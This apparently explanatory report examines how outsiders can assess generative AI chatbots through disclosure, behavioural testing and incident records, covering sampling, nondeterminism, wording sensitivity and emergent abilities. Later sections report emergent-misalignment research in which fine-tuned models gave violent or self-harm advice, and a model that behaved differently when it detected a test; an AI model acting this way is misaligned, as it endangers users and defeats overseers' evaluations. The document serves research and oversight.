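# Disclosure and Outside Monitoring of Generative AI Tools Whose Outputs Cannot Be Predicted

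## Generative models and the three kinds of evidence about them

A generative AI tool is software that produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and many other businesses run their own chatbots on the same technology. Unusually for a mass-market product, nobody, including the developer, can predict exactly what a tool will produce for a given user. Outsiders who want to know how a tool behaves therefore have to rely on three kinds of evidence: what the developer discloses about the design, the tool's answers to questions they put to it, and accounts of harm from people who used it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions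 beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

### From a message to a reply

The core of a generative AI tool is a generative model, a trained program that produces new output in response to an input. The model is a neural network, a very large arrangement of simple calculating units, and each connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm runs the network on enormous numbers of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong, so programmers do not write the model's behaviour line by line. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. In the second stage, post-training, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. The weights then usually stay fixed until the developer issues a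 new version.

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's website, "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood pressure tablets?" Before the chatbot answers, its software assembles a much longer text that the customer doesn't see. This text begins with the system prompt, which contains the provider's standing instructions on which subjects to cover, what tone to take and when to send people to a pharmacist. Next come descriptions of any tools, such as a search function over the chain's medicine leaflets, then the earlier part of the conversation, and finally the customer's question. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the system prompt in its Claude apps supplies the current date at the start of every conversation and encourages certain formatting habits. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted Claude's own account of further blocks that the product adds for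 memory, web search, citations and file creation, depending on which features are on.

The software next cuts the whole text into tokens, the units that the model processes. A token can be a single character, part of a word or a whole word. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?*, spaces and capitals also matter, so "red" and "Red" can become different tokens. The same article gives the rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words. By this rule, the customer's nine words come to about 12 tokens and a system prompt of 1,500 words to about 2,000, so the customer would have written less than one per cent of the text from which the model produces its answer.

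The model uses these tokens to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software samples one, meaning it chooses at random according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Some models first produce long intermediate reasoning, which the product may hide. If the output contains a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue. Many products also use separate filters to block harmful content in the customer's message or the finished reply. The interface then displays any reply that has not been blocked.

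### The model, the system and the companies behind them

The pharmacy's customers use a deployed system, which consists of the model and its instructions, filters, tools and interface. Bengio and colleagues contrast GPT-5, which is a model, with ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

Official documents often blur the line between an AI model and an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) collects definitions from academic papers and from more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It counts 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, and finds that many are ambiguous about where one ends and the other begins. For present-day AI, Sun and colleagues propose that the model consists of the trained weights and the architecture, meaning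 the exact specification of how to calculate with them. Everything else in the product belongs to the system, including a stored system prompt and any database from which the product retrieves documents. Filters are harder to classify because some are lists of written rules and others contain trained weights of their own. Sun and colleagues would sometimes count the second kind as part of a model.

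The same model can behave differently in two products. The system prompt in Anthropic's own apps does not apply to its API, through which other companies' software sends text to the model. A test showing that Claude declines a request in the app is therefore evidence about the app, but perhaps weaker evidence about a pharmacy chatbot that runs on the same model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the court also distinguished between a product and its underlying model. The court convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than with the model because system-level components they had added had elicited the output.

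AlienChat also shows that two companies may be responsible for different parts of one product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "developer" for a company that trains models from scratch or significantly extends what an existing model can do. A deployer makes a system available for use, and many deployers only integrate a model that someone else has trained. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, while the imagined pharmacy chain is only a deployer. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) notes that a single organisation used to design and deploy an advanced AI model for a single purpose, but now one company develops a model and many others adapt it, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for a harm. The developer knows how it trained the model, whereas the pharmacy knows what instructions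 it added and what its customers have complained about.

The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to providers and deployers. Other rules single out frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and each law sets its own threshold for that group. Brundage and colleagues use a moving threshold that counts a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best.

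### Disclosure, monitoring and audit

Disclosure is information about a system that its developer gives to users, the public, a regulator or an auditor. Examples include a published system prompt and a test report that the developer gives to a regulator in confidence.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, defines monitoring broadly as any type of measurement of a system after it has gone into at least partial operation. The measurement may be continuous, and it may check whether the system still works as intended, resists misuse or complies with the law. A deployer can monitor its own chatbot through the logs. Outsiders, who rarely have the logs, can repeat the same test questions every week or gather reports from users.

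ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard on testing, inspection and certification, defines an audit as a process of obtaining information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it fulfils "specified requirements". Someone has to state those requirements before the audit starts. Mökander and colleagues add that the auditor communicates the result to the people with a stake in it. Under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, asking a chatbot a thousand questions and counting the errors is evaluation, while checking whether a company's specific claim is true is verification. An audit may include both. The boundary between auditing and monitoring is less settled, and NIST's *New Report*, the page that announced the monitoring study, lists their relationship as an open question.

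Audits also differ by who carries them out. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out three types. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract, typically a buyer or someone the buyer hires, does the audit, as when a public agency checks a facial recognition product for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent body that neither built the system nor is buying it.

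Writers apply these labels inconsistently, and they disagree most about consulting firms hired by the developer. ISO/IEC class such a firm's work as first-party if the firm acts on the developer's behalf and under its control. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, calls it second-party and requires that a third-party auditor have no contract with the developer. Raji and colleagues observe that others would call the same consultant a third party. Writers also classify regulators differently. The ISO/IEC standard lists regulators who enforce consumer-protection law as an example of a second party because they represent users' interests, while Raji and colleagues treat an audit by the US Food and Drug Administration as third-party. Readers therefore cannot tell from the words "third-party audit" in a press release who chose the auditor or who paid.

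### Documents, behaviour and incidents

Mökander and colleagues describe an AI audit as an assessment of a system's "design, properties, or impact" against a standard. A different kind of evidence is relevant to each, and the pharmacy chatbot can illustrate all three kinds.

Evidence about design comes mainly from documents. The pharmacy chain might publish a specification in which it names the underlying model, lists the sources the chatbot can search, and promises that the chatbot will never recommend a dose for a child under two but will refer the parent to a pharmacist. An assessor could compare the specification with the actual system prompt, the filter settings and the pre-launch test records. An assessment based on records of how a company designed, trained, tested and managed a system is called a documentation audit.

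Evidence about behaviour comes from using the chatbot. An assessor might send it 500 questions written as if by worried parents, some direct and some roundabout, and have a pharmacist mark every reply that recommends a dose for a child under two. If the pharmacist marks six replies, the failure rate is 1.2 per cent. A failure rate is the share of outputs, over a stated set of inputs, that break a stated rule, so different questions or a different rule could change the figure. This kind of assessment is called a behavioural audit. The assessor here needs only black-box access, which is the ability to send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, an assessor could also inspect the model's weights and internal computations.

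The third kind of evidence is the incident record, a written account of a harm or near miss in which an AI system was involved. For example, a mother might complain that a chatbot told her the wrong dose of paracetamol for a ten-month-old baby, and that she noticed the mistake when she read the packet. The incident record would be the entry in the complaints log, with the date, her question, the reply and what happened next. In an incident-based audit, auditors start from such records and look for patterns and causes. If ten similar complaints arrived in the week after a change to the system prompt, the auditors would have reason to examine that change.

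Many audits combine the three kinds of evidence. Mökander and colleagues instead divide audits by whether they examine the developer's organisation, the model before release, or each application built on it. An audit of the pharmacy's application could use the specification, the 500 questions and the complaints log together.

### Why ordinary product inspection fits badly

The same pharmacy sells paracetamol tablets. An inspector checking a batch knows beforehand what a correct tablet contains. The inspector analyses a sample, compares the result with the amount on the label, and can extend the finding to the rest of the batch because the factory makes every tablet to one recipe. This is a form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC define as the demonstration that a product or process fulfils specified requirements.

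No label lists the correct reply to everything a customer might ask a chatbot. Mökander and colleagues call the possible outputs of generative systems nearly limitless and conclude that comprehensive protection against their risks in advance is infeasible. They add that even seemingly simple concepts such as truthfulness are hard to turn into a measure that works everywhere. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows general requirements and lets inspectors apply professional judgement. "Gives safe advice about medicines" could therefore serve as a requirement, although two pharmacists might still disagree about whether a particular reply meets it.

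It is also harder to generalize from a sample of replies than from a sample of tablets. Rao and colleagues write that AI systems may show "subtly or even vastly different behavior" under the same input conditions, so one good answer to the question about ibuprofen does not show what the next customer will receive.

The product can also change, because the pharmacy can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon and the developer can replace the underlying model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that a finding expire automatically when a key condition is no longer met.

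## Why the exact output cannot be known in advance

Two customers who typed the same question could receive different replies even if nobody changed the pharmacy's system prompt or the model behind it. The most direct cause is that the software is designed to draw each token at random.

### Chance in every token

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token i with score zᵢ, the probability is

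pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens. Suppose the reply so far is "Take the tablets with" and only three tokens could follow.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
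|---|---|---|---|
| food | 2 | 67% | 87% |
| water | 1 | 24% | 12% |
| milk | 0 | 9% | 2% |

At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and 7.39 divided by 11.11 is about 67 per cent. Halving the temperature doubles the gaps between the scores, so "food" takes a larger share. (The last column adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

The uncertainty compounds over a whole reply, so the complete text can be very improbable even when each token in it was likely. If a reply has 200 tokens and each had a 90 per cent chance when the software drew it, the probability of the complete text is 0.9 to the power of 200, or about 7 in 10 billion.

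Most of the other replies a model could have given would have meant much the same thing. "Take the tablets with food" and "Have some food with the tablets" give the same advice in different words, so the meaning of a reply is usually easier to predict than its wording. The exception is a sentence whose meaning depends on one token, such as the number in a dose.

### Variation at temperature zero

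The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so at that setting the software takes the token with the highest score. This method, called greedy decoding, removes the random draw, so one would expect the same input to give the same output every time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of that expectation. ("LLM" stands for large language model, a generative model for text, and "inference" means running a trained model.) The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to an open model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero, and let each reply run to 1,000 tokens. It received 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens,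 New York" and eight with "New York City".

The exact output cannot be known in advance partly because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. Running a model involves an enormous number of such additions.

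The order of the calculations must also change from one run to the next. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) points to the many parallel threads in a graphics chip, whose order of execution can vary. Thinking Machines Lab considers this explanation incomplete, since the usual calculations give identical results when repeated on identical data. It found that the main cause is batching. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the last digits of the scores. If two tokens are almost tied, this change can reverse their order. Other customers' requests can therefore affect which token is chosen and, because that token becomes part of the input, the rest of the reply.

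When the company replaced the relevant routines with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 replies were identical. The new versions were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short replies in a separate test with a smaller model.

Later measurements show that whole answers can often differ even when individual token choices rarely change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. The preferred token changed in 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19 per cent), always where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. But a long reply contains many steps, and in a test on school mathematics problems, 53.8 per cent of the generated answers differed somewhere between the two conditions. Further training to widen the gap between the leading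 tokens lowered this to 38.1 per cent but also reduced accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The effect can be large in models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the combinations, and answer length varied by about 9,000 tokens. Both variations disappeared on that set when the model ran with 32-bit numbers, which carry more digits than the usual 16-bit ones. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 32-bit numbers require roughly twice the memory and computation.

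Providers can therefore get repeatable output if they want it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), fixing the seed, the starting value of the random-number generator, controls only the sampling, so a provider needs both a fixed seed and deterministic inference. But even a repeatable reply can't be known in advance. To find out what a deterministic chatbot will say to a customer, the pharmacy has to run it on that customer's exact text, which it does not have until the customer sends it.

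### Small changes of wording

Running the chatbot on a similar question is an unreliable way to predict its answer to the exact one. For *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 500 problems from each of three standard tests without changing the correct answers. One problem was to find the total thickness of four books, which is 188 millimetres. Microsoft's Phi-4 model solved the original, a politer version and a version addressed to an artist. It failed when the problem was reworded as a series of smaller questions, replying that it had too little information.

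Results varied widely across eight open models. On a test of school mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8 per cent with the original wording. Its score fell to 38.0 per cent when a problem counted as solved only if the model answered every version correctly, and rose to 99.0 per cent when one correct version was enough. The lower figure partly reflects the strict counting, since a model with an independent 95 per cent chance of success on each of 20 versions would get all 20 right only 36 per cent of the time.

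The rates for single types of rewording are closer to what one customer would experience. Adding blank space turned 11.7 per cent of the eight models' correct answers into wrong ones, while splitting a problem into smaller questions did so for 48.9 per cent. No human checked the rewordings or the marking. This matters most for the split problems, because if a rewording accidentally dropped a fact, "too little information" would be the right reply. Thakur and colleagues also ran each version only once, at temperature zero, using the common serving program vLLM. Thinking Machines Lab had found that vLLM's output can vary at that setting, so some of the changes may come from how vLLM groups requests into batches rather than from the wording.

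A system's average accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about images of human tissue. Paraphrasing the questions changed between 8 and 23 per cent of the individual answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. The changes had little net effect because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong, or because the systems swapped one wrong answer for another. *KairosAgent* (2026), a paper on a forecasting system, found that rewording part of the system's prompt moved its accuracy by at most 1.95 percentage points. This figure is less reassuring than it appears because it does not measure how many individual answers changed.

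In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the latest from mid-2026, with five paraphrases of each task. Some models were much more sensitive to paraphrasing than others, and the latest were generally only modestly better. The same models dealt well with technical faults such as a tool that stopped responding.

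### More inputs than anyone can try

Similar questions can get different answers, and there are too many possible questions for a developer to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁶⁰ possible messages of 12 tokens, the length of the customer's question about ibuprofen. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, a trillion messages would remain.

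Some of a model's abilities may stay unknown until someone happens to type the right request. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on OpenAI's GPT-3. The developers had trained the model further for fantasy stories, but players found that with suitable inputs they could get it to discuss any subject, so the game still gave them access to everything the underlying model could do.

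The number of possible outputs multiplies over a conversation because each reply becomes part of the next input. If the pharmacy chatbot could answer in three meaningfully different ways at each of ten turns, one opening question could lead to 59,049 different conversations, without counting variation in what the customer says. A small early difference can also grow. If the chatbot asks first about the customer's age rather than about other medicines, it will receive different information and may end up giving different advice.

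Tools add material that neither the customer nor the developer wrote, such as a search result or an error message. An agent is a system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. Rabanser and colleagues had agents attempt each task five times, with the temperature set to zero where the provider allowed it (reasoning models did not). They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

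Consistency was low for every model. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts. The tests covered only two sets of tasks, one with just 26 customer-service cases, but the results are evidence against the idea that more capable models will automatically be more predictable.

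### Changes to the deployed system

All of this would be true even if the system never changed. But a provider can rewrite the system prompt, replace the model, adjust a filter or move the service to different chips, and customers may still see the same name and chat window. Rabanser and colleagues add changes outside the model, such as a reorganised database or an updated software library. They recommend repeating tests over time because performance may otherwise decline unnoticed. An outsider who sees a new kind of answer often cannot tell whether the system has changed or chance has produced a reply that was always possible.

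A company that updates a model knows what it changed but may not know the effect. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. Research on fine-tuning provides another example. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they expect this to change how it does one task and little else. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of computer code with security flaws. The result surprised them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. These included instructions for users to electrocute themselves, suggestions to use violence to make quick money, and calls to eradicate humanity.

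Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. "Misaligned" describes behaviour that conflicts with what developers and users want, and "emergent" means that the behaviour appears outside the subject of the training. Other groups have since produced it in many models and with other data, including bad medical advice. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent.

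The rates are hard to compare between studies. Most researchers have another model grade the answers to a few dozen questions or fewer, and the result depends on the questions, the grader and the cut-off score. A model that has become less competent may also look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore built a larger test with 3,202 items on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. They applied it to eight models, each fine-tuned separately on 13 datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. The effect therefore appears to come from the bad answers in the training data rather than from the questions or the fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate could still behave badly in quite different ways. Domingues and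 colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their results do not show how much a second run would have differed.

One of several competing explanations is that models learn something like a villainous character during their original training and that the narrow data strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence for this from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers found a pattern in the activations that they associated with such a character. Removing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to an untouched model produced misaligned answers. Other researchers emphasise the intentions that the training data seems to imply, or features of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider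 the question open because each explanation rests on different models and data.

The effect may be partly predictable. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could help predict which test questions it would answer badly afterwards. A developer could use such a method to choose what to check before an update, but would first have to suspect that narrow training might have broad effects.

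### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

A similar problem arises when a developer trains a larger model. Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic were the first to clearly state what they called a paradox, that the overall performance of large generative models is highly predictable while their specific abilities, inputs and outputs are not. They acknowledged that other researchers had already made each point separately, and they presented the combination as their contribution.

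The predictable part is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token across a large body of text. The loss falls smoothly as developers increase model size, training data and computing power. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the curve is a straight line over several orders of magnitude. Developers can extend the line to estimate a model's loss before training it.

Some individual abilities improved abruptly as models grew. In GPT-3's family of models, those with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 per cent of the time. The model with 13 billion weights did so 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion, 80 per cent. On a broad multiple-choice test, DeepMind's Gopher models with 6 billion weights or fewer scored near the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60 per cent. Ganguli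 and colleagues explain that any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict, so performance on it can change quickly while average performance barely changes. They infer that a harmful ability might also be absent from small models and appear in a larger one.

Jason Wei and colleagues soon listed 137 such "emergent abilities", according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the sudden jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the tests. An all-or-nothing test can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and successively larger models get each token right 60, 80 and 95 per cent of the time. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a completely correct answer rises from 0.6 to 11 to 60 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that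 a pass mark has the same effect, because a hidden score can rise gradually while the recorded result jumps from fail to pass.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the jumps should disappear when researchers use a finer measure. Many did, but *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that others remained. It measured the probability that models gave to the correct option in two multiple-choice tests, and this continuous measure also improved sharply once the loss fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists more tasks in which changing the metric does not smooth out the jump, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic symbols.

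Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for jumps in ability as individual models trained. They used small language models of five sizes, with ten copies of each that differed only in their random starting point. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long time and then rose abruptly. The timing of the rise varied randomly between copies, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

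The researchers also traced the rise to changes in attention, which a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. When they copied the attention patterns from the version of the model just after the jump into the version just before it, most of the new ability appeared at once. This is strong evidence of a real change inside the model, at least for models with up to 410 million weights.

A real jump in ability may still give advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small models that were identical except for their random starting points and watched for an internal component that has to form before a model can copy patterns from its input. The time the component formed predicted almost perfectly when the ability would appear, typically with about 15 per cent of the training up to that point still to go. The method works only if researchers know in advance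 which ability to look for and which component comes before it, and they know this for a few simple skills but not for the complicated abilities that most concern regulators.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps in performance but not all of them. Which sudden changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms remains an open question in the survey. In either case, a developer about to train a larger model still has difficulty predicting the jumps. An underlying score that improves smoothly helps only if someone has thought to measure it, and a user who needs the whole answer to be right will experience a jump anyway.

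### Explaining an output after the event

Failing to predict an output is different from failing to explain it. Thinking Machines Lab could explain why eight replies out of 1,000 said Feynman was born in "New York City", but no customer could have known beforehand which reply they would get. Conversely, developers predicted the loss of large models for years without being able to fully explain how the models achieved it.

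Interpretability research tries to explain models by examining their internal representations and computations. In small cases it can succeed completely. Barez and colleagues describe a network that had learned a form of clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. Researchers recovered its trigonometric method and could watch it develop during training before the test scores improved. In large models, researchers can change particular activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. They used a direction they found in its activations to suppress this awareness and observed how the model acted without it. The experiment showed that the direction influenced the behaviour, but it did not explain the whole mechanism.

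Current methods explain only a fraction of what a large model does. Barez and colleagues warn that a partial explanation may be worse than none if it creates false confidence. In their hypothetical example, a team searches 30 per cent of a model's computations, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe, but the mechanism is in the other 70 per cent. The tools can also mislead about the parts they cover. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, may reproduce the activations accurately through a different process from the model's own. An explanation that is correct for one version of a model may also not apply to the next.

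Many models also write out their reasoning, which seems to offer an easier way to explain their answers. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot writes, "Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so I should refer this customer to the pharmacist," and then does so. The model computes its answer from text that includes this reasoning, so the reasoning can influence the answer. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, tiny rounding differences changed the written reasoning, and the runs sometimes ended with different answers. An investigator could compare the text from two runs to see where they diverged.

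Reading a model's reasoning would not show that the stated reasons were the ones that mattered. The model generates its reasoning token by token, as it does the reply, and may not mention every influence. Barez and colleagues therefore say that researchers have to test whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the actual computation. One test is to change a detail and ask again. If the chatbot gives different advice to a customer who mentions being 70, but its reasoning never refers to age, the reasoning has left out an influence. Researchers can also alter the model's activations directly. Neither test can establish that an explanation is complete, because researchers can test only for influences they have thought of.

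### People and the weather

One might object that this kind of unpredictability is common. A pharmacy manager cannot predict exactly what a human pharmacist will say to the next customer, and no forecaster can say whether it will rain at three o'clock on a particular afternoon next spring. People still hire pharmacists and plan harvests because both pharmacists and weather are predictable in aggregate. A region has a typical spring rainfall, and an experienced pharmacist makes serious mistakes at a low and fairly stable rate. Ganguli and colleagues made the same comparison, writing that daily weather is less predictable than seasonal averages.

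An unpredictable sentence is not in itself a defect. Generative models have stable averages under fixed conditions. The tissue-image systems, for example, kept the same accuracy even when paraphrasing changed up to 23 per cent of their answers. An assessor can estimate a chatbot's failure rate without predicting any single reply, though estimating the rate of rare failures takes many tests.

But these averages hold only while conditions stay the same. Rainfall records cover decades and the climate usually changes slowly, whereas a product can receive a new model overnight. The Llama model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent after one round of fine-tuning, and nobody could have predicted the rise from the previous week's average. Errors are also more likely to be repeated across branches that use the same chatbot. A thousand pharmacists have different habits and gaps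 in their knowledge, so one person's error about children's doses tends to stay in one shop. If a thousand branches use the same chatbot, a question that triggers an error in one is likely to trigger it in the others, and the number of customers affected depends on how many ask that question.

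## What developers disclose about design

A failure rate applies only to a particular combination of model, instructions and filters, so an outsider who measures a failure rate needs to know what that combination was. The developer and the deployer know the combination and disclose part of it, in forms that range from a one-line label in a chat window to a confidential report for a regulator.

### Cards, prompts, frameworks and notices

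The model card is the best-known of these documents. It describes a model's intended uses, limits and test results. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. A system card covers the model as deployed, together with its safeguards, although companies use the two names loosely. Anyone can read a card on the developer's website. An assessor can use it to see which hazards the developer looked for, then look for others and try to repeat the published tests.

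Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests that developers report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the flagship models of 13 companies. Twelve published results from tests of ability, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts needed to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether a model scored well on a medical exam because it had memorised the questions.

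Companies can also choose which results to publish. Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) released the results of risk tests with the model. Wan and colleagues point out that good scores on ability tests help sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could help an injured customer sue.

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its models to behave in many situations. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is its constitution. Both companies train their models to follow these documents, but the training may not fully succeed, so a specification is mainly evidence of what the developer intended. A published system prompt is more direct evidence about the product because the model processes it in every conversation. But outsiders usually cannot confirm that the published text is complete, because a product may add further instructions, as Claude's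 apps do.

Documents also go out of date. All 13 companies published a log of changes to their models, but six published no rules for numbering and retiring versions. A business that builds on one of those six companies' models may struggle to tell whether last month's model card still describes the model it is using.

A frontier developer uses a safety framework to set out which model abilities it would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the thresholds above which they would consider a risk too high. Outsiders can check whether a company published the assessments it promised, but they usually can't check whether its staff interpreted the results correctly.

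The simplest disclosure is a notice to users. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. It also requires providers of tools that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can detect. An outsider can check the notice by opening the chat window and the mark by running detection software on a file, but neither check helps an assessor judge whether a chatbot's advice is sound.

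### From a help page to a testable claim

Suppose the pharmacy chain adds a memory feature to its chatbot and writes on its help page, "The assistant remembers your allergies, and you can make it forget them at any time." An assessor cannot test this claim as it stands. "Remembers" could cover one conversation or several years. "Forget" could mean that the chatbot stops using the information, that the chain erases it from its database, or that the developer also removes it from the data used to train later models.

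The chain might also publish its system prompt, which tells the chatbot to read the customer's saved notes at the start of every conversation and check them before discussing any medicine. The assessor could then predict that if a customer mentions a penicillin allergy and a week later asks in a new conversation about amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the chatbot will warn her that she is allergic to it. If she deletes the note and asks again, the reply will not mention her allergy.

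To test the chatbot's memory, the assessor could open 100 accounts, mention the allergy in each, ask about amoxicillin a week later and count the replies without a warning. Because a chatbot might mention penicillin allergy to everyone who asks about amoxicillin, the assessor also needs 100 comparison accounts in which nobody has mentioned an allergy, and should count only warnings that refer to the customer's own allergy. To test forgetting, the assessor would delete the notes, ask again and check whether the replies still differ from those in the comparison accounts.

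Even a perfect result would show only that the chatbot no longer used the notes. The chain could still have a copy in a backup, or the developer could already have trained a model on the conversation, and the replies might look the same. To check, the assessor would need the company's data-retention policy and then its records. These policies are often incomplete. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, among others, did not explain whether and how the companies would remove a user's data from training sets after a deletion request.

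### How well documents predict behaviour

No document determines what a model will produce, so a sceptic might argue that an assessor could skip the documents and test the chatbot directly. Research on fairness partly supports this objection. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers still have a limited understanding of how development decisions lead to unfair results in use. They dispute the common assumption that a developer can ensure fairness by choosing its training data carefully. They add that disclosure does not guarantee accountability, and that it can do harm if it reveals sensitive information or takes readers too much effort to use.

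Raman and colleagues nevertheless recommend that companies supplying models disclose whom they supply, and that deployers disclose information about their users and how the system personalises its replies. An assessor who knew that most of a chatbot's users were over 70 would choose different test questions.

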